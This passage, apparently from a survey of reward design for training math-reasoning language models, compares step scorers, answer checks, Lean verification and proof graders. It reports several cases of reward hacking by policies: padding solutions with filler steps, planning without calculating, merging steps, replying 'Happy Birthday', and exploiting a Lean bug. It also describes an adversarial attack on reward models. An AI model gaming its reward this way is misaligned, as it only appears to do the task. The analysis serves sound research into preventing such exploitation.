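Some problems have an answer key, which a preference model would not use, but need a better verifier than a set of rules. Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on problems whose answers are equations, matrices, piecewise functions and similar objects. The model's average score on their benchmarks rose from 13.3% to 16.3% when Math-Verify checked the answers, and to 31.8% when GPT-OSS-120B compared them with the key.

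Trainers can also combine the two kinds of reward, using each on the problems that suit it. Yin and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter policy on an equal mix of mathematics and chat prompts. They divided the preference scores by 20 to bring them closer to the scale of the exact-match reward. With exact match used for mathematics and the preference model for chat, the policy scored 81.0% on MATH-500 and 14.1% on the AIME, compared with 78.6% and 12.9% when the preference model was used for both. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was lower, at 46.5% compared with 54.0%.

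## Learned scores for whole solutions and for single steps

A preference reward model learns to predict which of two responses a judge would choose. If the training problems have answer keys, developers can instead train a model on whether solutions are correct. An outcome reward model takes a problem and a whole solution and predicts the chance that the solution is correct. A process reward model scores each step separately.

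Step scores could make up for two weaknesses of exact match. Exact match gives every token of a solution the same credit, and it gives no signal when all the rollouts in a group are wrong.

### Labels and losses

To train an outcome reward model, developers sample solutions, check the answers against the key, and label each solution 1 or 0. The model produces a score s between 0 and 1, and training minimises the binary cross-entropy loss, where y is the label:

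$$L = -\,y\log s-(1-y)\log(1-s)$$

For a correct solution, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. These scores don't have the unknown offset of preference scores, because the loss depends on each score on its own. Developers can apply the loss only at the last token or at every token. Applying the loss at every token also trains the model to estimate how likely an unfinished solution is to end correctly.

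A process reward model typically applies the same loss to each step and averages it over the solution's steps. Training programs often treat the text between two blank lines as one step. Getting the step labels is the hard part, because an answer key doesn't show which steps are sound.

In 2022, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues compared feedback on final answers with feedback on steps. In 2023, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI released PRM800K, a dataset in which people had marked whether each step was correct, and used step scores to choose among finished solutions. Researchers have since trained many process reward models on these labels. Even careful human labelling is unreliable, and Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K are wrong.

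Math-Shepherd introduced a cheaper way to label steps that needs only final answers. A language model finishes a solution several times from the end of a given step. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used eight completions and labelled the step correct if at least one reached the right answer. They sampled 16 solutions per question, so a question would take 1,280 completions if each solution had ten steps.

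These labels measure whether the model can still reach the answer, not whether the step is correct. If each completion succeeds with probability q, the step is labelled correct with probability 1 − (1 − q)⁸. A wrong step on an easy problem, from which the model recovers 30% of the time, has a 94% chance of being labelled correct. A sound step on a hard problem, from which the model succeeds only 5% of the time, has a 34% chance.

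Some developers accept this and define the step score as the chance of reaching the right answer. *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (Li and Li, 2024) shows that for an idealised policy this chance rises with each correct step and falls with each wrong one. Cross-entropy treats the steps separately, so Li and Li replaced it with a loss that ranks the steps within a solution. When the resulting model was used to choose among solutions by Llama-3-70B-Instruct, accuracy on MATH-500 was 51.4%, compared with 39.8% for an earlier kind of process reward model.

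Choosing among finished solutions demands much less of a reward model than training a policy does. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude that process reward models are often better than outcome reward models at choosing solutions, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear.

### Adding learned scores to exact match

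Gao and colleagues ran an early controlled test of both kinds of score. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO for up to five passes through the MathInstruct questions. Each run combined an exact-match reward with a different learned score. A right answer earned 5 points, and the learned scores had a weight of 1. The table shows accuracy on the MATH test set, first with greedy decoding, where the policy always picks its most probable token, and then with sampling.

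| Reward | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Exact match | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Exact match + outcome score | 30.57% | 27.12% |
| Exact match + step scores, after one pass | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| Exact match + standardised step scores, after two passes | 29.66% | 27.14% |
| The same run after five passes | 12.36% | 12.84% |

The outcome score made no difference, as one would expect, since an outcome reward model estimates the result of a check that the training program has already run. Gao and colleagues note that the developers of Qwen2.5-Math had also used an outcome score to shape the reward. This lack of effect may not carry over to GRPO, where fractional scores would at least give a signal in groups whose answers all receive the same exact-match score.

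The step scores did serious harm because the program added them up, so every extra step with a positive score raised the total. A step near the start of a typical solution scored above 0.9, so six unnecessary steps could earn more than a right answer. The policy learned to write more and more short steps, and eventually some contained only one word or an emoji. One solution earned 146.42 points with steps such as "Step ready", which scored 0.12, and "Step nothing", which scored 0.13.

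### The Delta and Clip rules

Gao and colleagues proposed two ways to stop the padding. The Delta rule replaces each step's score with the difference between it and the next step's score. For a solution of K steps with scores s₁ to s_K, the rewards are

$$r_k=\begin{cases}s_k-s_{k+1} & k<K-1\\ s_{K-1} & k=K-1\\ 0 & k=K\end{cases}$$

The last step gets no step reward because exact match already covers it. When the program adds up the rewards, every score except the first cancels:

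$$(s_1-s_2)+(s_2-s_3)+\dots+(s_{K-2}-s_{K-1})+s_{K-1}=s_1$$

A score can't exceed 1, so the total reward can't either, however many steps the policy writes. If four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6, their rewards are 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0, which add up to 0.9.

The same cancellation happens when rewards are summed from any later step. PPO credits a step with all the reward that follows it, which under the Delta rule is the step's own score s_k plus the exact-match reward. A filler step that scores 0.12 therefore gets 0.12 on top of the exact-match reward. With plain step scores, it would also get credit for all the filler after it.

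The Delta rule resembles potential-based shaping, an older technique that also makes rewards cancel. In shaping, a step's reward is the new score minus the previous one, and Li and Li cite a 1999 result that this leaves the best policy unchanged. The Delta rule subtracts the next score instead, which changes what the policy is trained to do. It favours steps that score well, even if they don't make the final answer more likely to be right. The rule removes the incentive to pad, but wrong scores still affect training.

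The Clip rule sets a threshold η and pays nothing for scores above it:

$$r_k=\min(s_k-\eta,\;0)$$

With η = 0.7, for example, a step that scores 0.98 gets a reward of 0 and one that scores 0.12 gets −0.58. Extra steps can never raise the total, and low-scoring ones lower it. But a policy can avoid penalties by writing very few steps.

With Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, greedy accuracy was 30.30% with Clip, 30.68% with Delta and 31.44% with both. The combination beat exact match by 0.86 points, or 43 of the 5,000 test problems. That difference is too small to mean much for a single pair of runs. Gao and colleagues then repeated the comparison on five more models.

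| Starting model | Greedy, exact match | Greedy, with Clip and Delta | Sampled, exact match | Sampled, with Clip and Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 30.58% | 31.44% | 27.05% | 28.20% |
| Qwen2-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 70.26% | 70.94% | 66.29% | 68.13% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 76.34% | 76.78% | 74.22% | 74.63% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 60.14% | 60.54% | 56.39% | 58.17% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct | 76.42% | 76.00% | 73.12% | 74.09% |
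| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 83.16% | 83.38% | 79.95% | 81.22% |

Sampled accuracy rose for all six models, by 1.2 points on average, so the benefit is probably real. Greedy accuracy rose by only 0.4 points on average, and pass@16 by 0.1. Step scores therefore seem to have made the policies slightly more consistent, without helping them solve many problems that policies trained with exact match could not.

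### Scoring a solution by its worst step

A chain of reasoning is only as good as its weakest step, and researchers who use step scores to choose among solutions often compare the lowest score in each. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, brought this rule into training with a method they call PURE. They trained a process reward model on PRM800K that gives wrong steps negative scores. PURE then multiplies each score by a weight that is largest for the lowest score:

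$$r_i^{*}=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\;r_i$$

With the paper's setting of T = 0.1, step scores of 0.9, 0.8, −0.5 and 0.6 become almost exactly 0, 0, −0.5 and 0. The first three steps then each get a return of −0.5, because they led to the mistake or contain it, and the step after it gets 0.

Cheng and colleagues illustrate the difference with a wrong solution of nine steps, in which the first three describe a plan and the rest carry it out. When the program adds up the scores, the opening step gets a return of +2.54 and the first wrong step gets −1.07. Training would make the policy plan more and calculate less. With PURE's weights, every step gets a negative return, and the first wrong step gets the lowest. (This example uses T = 1, which spreads the blame more evenly.)

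They trained three Qwen models on about 8,000 MATH problems, with 64 problems per update and eight rollouts per problem. One run used exact match on every problem, another used only step scores, and a third used step scores on every problem and added exact match on a random tenth of them. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before training | Exact match | Step scores | Mix |
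|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

Step scores alone did about as well as exact match, and mixing the two did best for all three models. The mix's largest lead over exact match, 5 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, is the least convincing because most of it comes from the 40 AMC problems, where the mix scored 82.5% and the other two runs 60.0%. Without the AMC problems, that lead shrinks to 0.6 points, compared with about 3.4 points for each of the other two models.

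The step-score result for Qwen2.5-7B is also somewhat doubtful, because *Stop Summation* reports the same five benchmark scores elsewhere as the result of a 230-step run with the mix. One of the two labels is probably wrong.

Each figure comes from the run's best saved checkpoint, which especially helps the runs with only step scores because all of them eventually ended in reward hacking. In the run that Cheng and colleagues plot, exact-match accuracy fell sharply from about training step 270 while the step scores kept rising. A trainer who stopped later would have got a much worse policy, and knowing when to stop requires some problems with answer keys. Runs that added up the step scores did even worse. They collapsed at training step 25, and by training step 80 their average was around 30%, below the starting model's 39.5%.

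### How policies exploit step scores

Padding was only one of the tricks that policies learned. Cheng and colleagues found three others:

- The policy described how to solve a problem without doing any of the calculations, because planning steps scored well. This happened when the program added up the scores.
- It stopped using blank lines, so the scorer saw the whole solution as one step. The cause was a baseline that penalised solutions with more steps.
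- It replied "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or wrote nothing at all. The scorer reads from left to right and sees nothing wrong with such an opening, because it can't tell that no solution will follow.

The third was the most common outcome in runs that used only step scores, and PURE's weights didn't prevent it. Adding up step scores rewards long solutions full of harmless steps, while using the lowest score rewards short solutions with fewer chances for a mistake.

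Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested existing process reward models more directly. When they rephrased solutions without changing the mathematics, the scores usually changed by less than 0.1, as they should. They then paired solutions with unrelated questions. A 7-billion-parameter Skywork model typically lowered its score by about 0.8, but Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B often left the score almost unchanged.

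Tiwari and colleagues also searched for 100-token sequences to raise the scores of flawed solutions. On a smaller Skywork model, the sequences raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.95, and they also worked on solutions to problems that the search hadn't used. The attack failed on the Qwen model, perhaps because the researchers took its lowest step score as the score of the whole solution.

The Qwen scorer resisted this attack but was still exploited in reinforcement learning. Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME problems using only step scores, which rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%. The policy learned to write elaborate but faulty reasoning for the Skywork scorer, and to avoid errors by writing very little for the Qwen scorer. About 43% of the gain in score came from style, and Gupta and Joshi report that this part disappeared when the responses were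 rephrased. A model this small would solve few AIME problems under any reward, so the high scores on wrong solutions are better evidence of exploitation than the low accuracy.

### Ways to combine a check with a score

If trainers have an answer key, they can use exact match to limit the damage from bad step scores. Several methods do this, and they produce quite different updates from the same scores. In the invented group below, a process reward model has given each of four solutions one overall score.

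| | Solution A | Solution B | Solution C | Solution D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Learned score | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Advantage, exact match alone | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Advantage, learned score alone | +0.73 | −1.36 | +1.15 | −0.52 |
| Advantage, plain sum | +1.10 | +0.89 | −0.91 | −1.08 |
| Advantage, separate normalisation | +1.73 | −0.36 | +0.15 | −1.52 |
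| Advantage, strict priority | +2.00 | +0.67 | −0.67 | −2.00 |

The learned score alone would reinforce the wrong solution C most strongly. A weighted sum is the simplest remedy. If r_v is the exact-match reward, r_p the learned score and α the weight on exact match, the combined reward is

$$R=\alpha\,r_v+(1-\alpha)\,r_p$$

The overall scale of the reward doesn't affect GRPO, so α = 0.5 is equivalent to the plain sum. If scores lie between 0 and 1, any α above 0.5 guarantees that right solutions get a higher reward than wrong ones, but an α below 0.5 doesn't.

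Separate normalisation standardises each reward within the group before adding the rewards together, so that neither dominates because of its scale. But the learned scores in the example differ by at most 0.12, and standardising gives those small differences as much weight as the difference between right and wrong, so the wrong solution C gets a higher advantage than the right solution B.

A third approach uses the learned score only when exact match gives every answer in a group the same reward. The group in the table contains both right and wrong answers, so its advantages would come from exact match alone.

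Strict priority ranks correct solutions above incorrect ones and uses the learned score only to break ties. It then spaces the advantages evenly from +2 to −2, as GOPO does with preference scores.

### Consulting the score only when every rollout fails

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses step scores only for groups in which every answer is wrong. Such groups are common. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct got every attempt wrong on 45.6% of MATH problems, and one pass of GRPO reduced this only to 39.9%. On the harder DAPO problems, the figures were 82.9% before and 78.2% after.

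For these groups, VeriGate adds up the scores from each step to the end of the solution. It then standardises the totals over all the steps in the group, so different steps of one solution can get different advantages:

$$A_{i,j}=\frac{c_{i,j}-\bar c}{\sigma(c)},\qquad c_{i,j}=\sum_{k\ge j}s_{i,k}$$

Here s_{i,k} is the score of step k in solution i, and c̄ and σ(c) are the mean and standard deviation of the totals.

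Agrawal and colleagues prove that shifting or scaling every total in a group equally leaves the advantages unchanged, and they present this as a protection against reward hacking. But it doesn't protect against padding. If all steps score 0.5, the first step of an eight-step solution has a total of 4 and the first step of a four-step solution has a total of 2, so the longer solution is favored. Ordinary GRPO has the same invariance for whole-solution scores, and policies still exploit those scores.

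The ablations show that the restriction to failed groups protects the policy much more. Agrawal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models with eight rollouts per problem and tested them on six benchmarks. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Reward | 1.5B policy | 7B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with GRPO | 24.8% | 42.0% |
| Exact match with Dr. GRPO | 26.6% | Not tested |
| Product of the step scores, no exact match | 10.0% | 40.9% |
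| The same product, only in failed groups | 26.7% | Not tested |
| VeriGate's step advantages in all groups | 21.7% | Not tested |
| VeriGate | 27.8% | 43.6% |

Without exact match, the product of the step scores ruined the smaller policy, but it did slightly better than GRPO with exact match when applied only to failed groups. VeriGate's own step advantages did worse than exact match when applied to every group. In another test, adding the exact-match reward to every step score in all groups didn't help consistently, whatever its weight.

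VeriGate improved on GRPO by 3.0 points for the smaller policy and 1.6 points for the larger. The paper's headline figures of about 20% and 12% are averages of relative gains, which small benchmarks can distort. The larger policy's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 6.67% to 10%, or from two problems to three, and that one problem accounts for about two-thirds of the 12% figure. Dr. GRPO, which uses no step scores, achieved more than half of VeriGate's gain over GRPO on the smaller policy, and it scored higher than VeriGate on MATH-500 (44.4% against 41.6%).

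Agrawal and colleagues also trained the smaller policy only on 2,969 MATH problems that it still failed completely after a pass of GRPO. It then scored 20.0% on MATH-500 with exact match as the reward and 35.0% with VeriGate, so step scores clearly helped when exact match gave almost no signal. But the product of step scores did just as well, at 36.4%, and GRPO on all the problems reached 39.8%.

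### Strict priority for the check

Pronesti and colleagues' method, G3PO, gives exact match strict priority. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for one pass through the MATH training problems, with eight rollouts per problem and step scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The averages below cover seven benchmarks, with 32 samples per problem.

| Reward | Rule for the advantages | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
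| None (before training) | None | 28.0% |
| Exact match alone | GRPO | 37.4% |
| Step score alone | GRPO | 36.4% |
| Weighted sum, α = 0.2 | GRPO | 36.0% |
| Plain sum | GRPO | 37.5% |
| Weighted sum, α = 0.8 | GRPO | 39.5% |
| Both | Separate normalisation | 37.6% |
| Exact match alone | Ranking, as in GOPO | 36.0% |
| Both | Strict priority (G3PO) | 42.1% |

The plain sum was no better than exact match, while G3PO beat it by 4.7 points and outperformed every other combination on all seven benchmarks. Pronesti and colleagues attribute the gain to the strict priority of the check, but this can't be the whole explanation. With scores between 0 and 1, the weighted sum with α = 0.8 produces the same ranking as G3PO, because it also puts every right solution above every wrong one and orders solutions with the same verdict by their step scores.

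The difference is in how far apart the advantages are. In the earlier example, the advantages of the two right solutions differ by 0.21 under the plain sum and by 1.33 under strict priority, so G3PO gives the step score much more influence among solutions with the same verdict. But raising α from 0.5 to 0.8, which gives the step score less influence, improved accuracy by 2 points. Because the two changes have opposite effects on the step score's influence and each method had only one training run, some of these gaps may be due to chance.

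The 37.4% for exact match is also a fairly weak baseline. In the same evaluation, two published models that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used no step scores reached 40.2% and 41.3%. Their training data and methods were different, but their results show that better training with exact match could achieve much of G3PO's gain.

In a longer run, strict priority reduced the harm from reward hacking but did not prevent it. When Pronesti and colleagues tripled the training time, accuracy on MATH fell by 0.5 points with G3PO, from 78.1% to 77.6%, compared with 1.6 points with the plain sum. With G3PO, the average step score still rose from 0.64 to 0.77, and responses became 1.9 times as long. In a group with both right and wrong answers, a wrong solution cannot rank above a right one, however it is worded. But when the answers are all right or all wrong, the step score alone determines the ranking.

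Strict priority also makes the checker's errors more harmful. If the checker rejects a right answer because of its format, that solution ranks below every accepted one, however good its steps are. With a weighted sum, a high step score could partly offset the error.

### Whether step scores add information

The clearest finding is that carelessly combining step scores with exact match lowers accuracy. When Gao and colleagues added raw step scores to exact match, their policy's accuracy fell to 11.16%. The Clip and Delta rules mainly restored the accuracy that exact match alone would have given, and the gains beyond that are much smaller than the losses these rules prevent.

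Some evidence suggests that the scores also contribute useful information. Cheng and colleagues' policies learned about as well from step scores alone as from exact match, at least until reward hacking began. Part of the information in the scores came from people who had labelled steps in solutions to MATH problems for PRM800K, so the scorer had learned from problems very similar to those used to train the policies.

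A stronger test would keep the combination rule and replace the step scores with random numbers. The row of G3PO's table for GOPO with only an exact-match reward comes close to this. GOPO gives every solution its own rank, so with this reward it orders the right solutions arbitrarily among themselves, and the wrong ones too. This run averaged 36.0%, while G3PO, which used step scores for the same ordering, averaged 42.1%, which suggests that the scores carry information that exact match lacks. A gap of 6 points is unlikely to be sampling noise, but it's hard to say how much of it would remain if training were repeated.

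The scores may also be least reliable where they are most needed. Agrawal and colleagues found that step scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH-500 but much less well on the DAPO problems, where many right solutions got low scores. VeriGate relies on the scorer when a policy fails all its attempts, which usually means the problem is hard. When they compared policies on such problems, a second process reward model gave VeriGate's solutions a score of 0.14 and those of a policy trained on the product of step scores only 0.03. The two policies' average exact-match rewards were almost identical, at 0.016 and 0.017. VeriGate's higher score may reflect better reasoning, but it didn't lead to more right answers.

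The scorers in these experiments were usually at least as large as the policies. A 7-billion-parameter scorer can probably teach a 1.5-billion-parameter policy some mathematics, but it may teach a much stronger policy little. All the policies were Qwen models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. Using Qwen is typical of the field. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

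## Rewards for proofs

A problem such as "Prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers" already states its conclusion. Valid and invalid proofs both end with that conclusion, so the reward has to depend on the argument rather than the final answer. Researchers have tried using programs to check proofs written in a formal language and language models to grade proofs written in ordinary prose.

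### Right answers from false arguments

Exact match ignores the argument even when a problem has an answer. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines solutions by a version of Qwen3-4B-Base that was rewarded only for right answers. One problem asked for all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation. After two failed guesses, the model wrote the correct pair, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, without deriving it. It checked the equation only for n = 1, then made an algebra mistake while arguing that no other pair works.

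Mang and colleagues call such a jump a miracle step. Their other categories of false argument include unproved assumptions that happen to hold and numerical coincidences, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. They suspect that in miracle steps the model often remembers the answer from pretraining, which exact match rewards as much as deriving it. When they made the model answer without reasoning, the right answer was among its 64 most likely answers for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for the other categories.

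### AlphaProof and Lean

Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The writer applies tactics, which are small programs that each change what is left to prove. Lean's trusted core, the kernel, then verifies the resulting proof. The simplest reward is 1 if the kernel accepts the proof and 0 if it doesn't.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which treats proving as a one-player game in which each tactic is a move. A network with 3 billion parameters proposes tactics and estimates how many more the proof needs. A tree search tries them in Lean and discards the invalid ones. Each tactic earns a reward of −1, so shorter proofs score higher. If a tactic splits the goal into two parts that need 4 and 7 more tactics, the return after the split is −7, because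 only the longest branch counts. This encourages the system to split goals into parts of similar difficulty.

The network then learns to predict the tactics in the proofs that Lean has verified. Unlike a policy trained with GRPO, it doesn't learn from failed attempts.

People have written far too few problems in Lean for training on this scale, so a Gemini model translated about 1 million ordinary problems into about 80 million formal statements, with many versions of each. AlphaProof tries to prove some statements and disprove others, so it can learn even from a mistranslated statement that is false. Training favours new problems and those AlphaProof solves only some of the time, much as DAPO keeps only groups with mixed results.

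The table shows the share of problems solved. A TPU is one of Google's AI chips.

| Computing per problem | miniF2F (school competitions) | Past IMO problems, without geometry | Putnam (undergraduate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

In the last two rows, AlphaProof also trained on variants of each target problem, such as simpler or more general versions. It used this method at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where it proved three of the five non-geometry problems after two to three days of training on each. Experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

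Lean's proof checking also helps much smaller projects. *Reap* (2026) describes a lightweight prover that solved 134 miniF2F test problems within eight attempts after supervised fine-tuning and 191 after five stages of reinforcement learning.

Lean can also check individual steps without a learned scorer. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) combines a reward for the whole proof with rewards for single tactics, and distinguishes a tactic that works but leaves goals unproved from one that contains an error. A policy can't get Lean to accept an invalid tactic, though a valid tactic may still not help complete the proof.

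### Errors in the formal statement

The kernel certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but that statement may not match the intended problem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) gives many examples. Lean defines 2/0 as 0, and for natural numbers it defines 2 − 3 as 0, so a formula can look right but mean something else. In one combinatorics problem, the translated assumptions contradicted each other, which made any conclusion provable. The AI system Aristotle resolved Erdős Problem 124 by proving a weaker statement than Erdős intended, and people noticed the mistranslation only because the proof was trivial.

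Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, and in 398 cases a machine-checked certificate confirmed the defect. These numbers don't give an error rate, because the versions overlap and more than half of the confirmed defects are in one benchmark, ProverBench.

Such defects can raise or lower scores. After Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements, one of the two provers they tested solved three of them and the other solved two. But statements that are easier than the originals inflate both provers' scores, and correcting weakened statements in the ProofNet benchmark lowered pass rates.

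In training, a mistranslated statement probably does less harm than a wrong answer key. A wrong key rewards false mathematics, while an accepted Lean proof is valid mathematics even if it answers a different question. Mistranslation mainly wastes computing time on trivial or impossible problems. AlphaProof's translator got only 60% of a sample of 50 IMO problems right on the first attempt, and training still worked. A mistranslation becomes serious when someone presents the proof as a solution to the original problem.

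Bugs in the checking software are more dangerous in training, because a policy can learn to exploit them. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, one tactic could report success without a complete proof, and at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. As a safeguard, AlphaProof rechecks every finished proof with the standard Lean program and allows only Lean's three usual axioms.

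### DeepSeekMath-V2

DeepSeek chose the other approach, a grader that reads proofs in ordinary language. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, started with 17,503 competition problems that call for proofs. An existing DeepSeek model wrote the proofs, and mathematicians graded a sample of them on a three-point scale:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omitted details
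- 0 for a fatal error or a critical gap

The grader is itself a language model trained by reinforcement learning. It lists the faults it finds in a proof and then gives a score. If its response has the required format, its reward is 1 minus the distance between its score and the expert's.

This reward doesn't depend on whether the criticisms are true. A grader could correctly give a bad proof a score of 0 because of a fault it had made up. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts rate the grader's criticisms, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the faults exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the grader's scores stayed just as accurate. The meta-verifier supplied both the training signal and these ratings, so the true improvement may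 be smaller.

The policy writes a proof and then grades its own work. If the format is right, its reward is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\,m$$

where s is the grader's score for the proof, s′ is the score the policy gives itself, and m is the meta-verifier's rating of the self-assessment. The table assumes that m is 1.

| Grader's score | Policy's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
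| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The policy always receives a higher reward for admitting a mistake than for hiding it, but the reward for a correct proof is far higher than for a wrong proof whose mistakes it admits. The second term can provide a signal even when every proof in a group is wrong, because the policy can learn which self-assessments were accurate.

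As the policy improved, its mistakes became harder to find, so the grader needed new training examples. Shao and colleagues ran the grader many times on each new proof and had the meta-verifier check the faults the grader reported. A proof got the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses supported, or a 1 if the meta-verifier confirmed none of the reported faults. They sent unclear cases to experts or discarded them. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced human labelling.

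The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Experts graded these proofs. The results depended on a large search, which began with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each proof, and continued for up to 16 rounds of revision. They therefore reflect the combined effect of the policy, the grader and the search, and don't isolate the effect of the reward.

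### Rubric rewards for smaller models

A rubric is a marking scheme for a particular problem. Mang and colleagues trained a grader to score solutions against rubrics and used it to train Qwen3-4B-Base. Their comparison with answer-only training is the most direct available. On the 2024 AIME, they counted a right answer only if the reasoning was also sound, as CoT-Pass@K does. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the success rate was 26.7% after answer-only training and 62.6% after rubric training, and miracle steps fell by 71%. The AIME doesn't ask for proofs, so these results are better evidence about sound reasoning than about proof writing.

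For *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) collected about 5,000 olympiad proof problems, and Gemini 3 Pro wrote a seven-point rubric for each. One rubric gives 1 point for an inequality, 4 for proving that a sequence is bounded and 2 for proving that it is periodic. Partial credit lets GRPO distinguish between incomplete proofs.

QED-Nano is a version of Qwen3-4B-Thinking that was first fine-tuned on proofs written by DeepSeekMath-V2. It was then trained with GRPO, using 16 rollouts per problem and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS as the grader. The first two benchmarks below test proofs, with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, and the third tests final answers.

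| Model | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 20.4% | 19.5% | 55.8% |
| The same model after fine-tuning | 39.5% | 33.3% | 57.5% |
| QED-Nano, after rubric rewards | 40.0% | 44.9% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 27.6% | 26.1% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 34.1% | 33.7% | 70.5% |

QED-Nano wrote better proofs than a Qwen model nearly 60 times its size, but only part of its improvement came from the rubric reward. Imitating DeepSeekMath-V2 produced almost all of the gain on IMO-ProofBench, where reinforcement learning added half a point, but reinforcement learning added 11.6 points on ProofBench. Gemini both graded the proofs and wrote the training rubrics, so QED-Nano may have learned to write proofs that Gemini in particular scores highly. An experienced human evaluator who read a sample of the proofs agreed with Gemini on most problems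 and found no clear sign of reward hacking.

Training can also use exact match first and proof grading second. In *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on 338,000 examples, then trained it on 8,967 problems with checkable answers. Solutions with right answers often still had gaps or missing cases, so they included a second stage that added 16,287 problems without checkable answers and used DeepSeekMath-V2 to accept or reject whole solutions, except in physics. The final model scored 57.6% on IMO-ProofBench in a single attempt, and 70.2% when it could repeatedly check and revise its proofs.

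### Comparing Lean with a grader

Lean produces far fewer false positives than graders do because, apart from software bugs, it never accepts an invalid proof of the formal statement. If a model also writes the statement, however, wrong answers can still be accepted. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translates answers into Lean and then proves them, and about 15% of the answers it accepts are wrong. Graders make mistakes on the proofs themselves. Qu and colleagues measured how far each solution scored above or below the average for its problem. On this measure, their chosen grader differed from human markers by an average of 1.2 points on a seven-point scale.

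A grader can also become less reliable as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier, not specific to proofs, that had no reference answer. It rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. Proof graders face the same difficulty when mistakes become subtler, which is why DeepSeek kept retraining its own.

Checking a proof with Lean usually takes less compute than grading it with a language model, which has to read the whole proof and write out its reasoning. In QED-Nano's training, each batch contained 1,024 proofs to grade. Li and colleagues sent answers to a language model only when simpler checks had failed, but in the proof stage, DeepSeekMath-V2, which has 685 billion parameters, read every mathematical solution.

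Using Lean takes more work before a proof is checked than during the check itself. Translating statements into Lean for AlphaProof took about 100,000 TPU days, or nearly two TPU minutes per statement, and the main training took another 80,000 TPU days. The policy also has to learn a language in which people have written relatively little mathematics.

Graders cover more kinds of problem than Lean does. Lean can check only what its users can express with the available definitions, and its mathematical library was too limited for olympiad geometry when Hubert and colleagues built AlphaProof. Combinatorics was possible but difficult. With the largest computing budget, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of past IMO problems in number theory but only 20.3% in combinatorics. DeepSeek's grader could mark geometry and combinatorics proofs without translation into Lean.

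### Whether training on answers improves proofs

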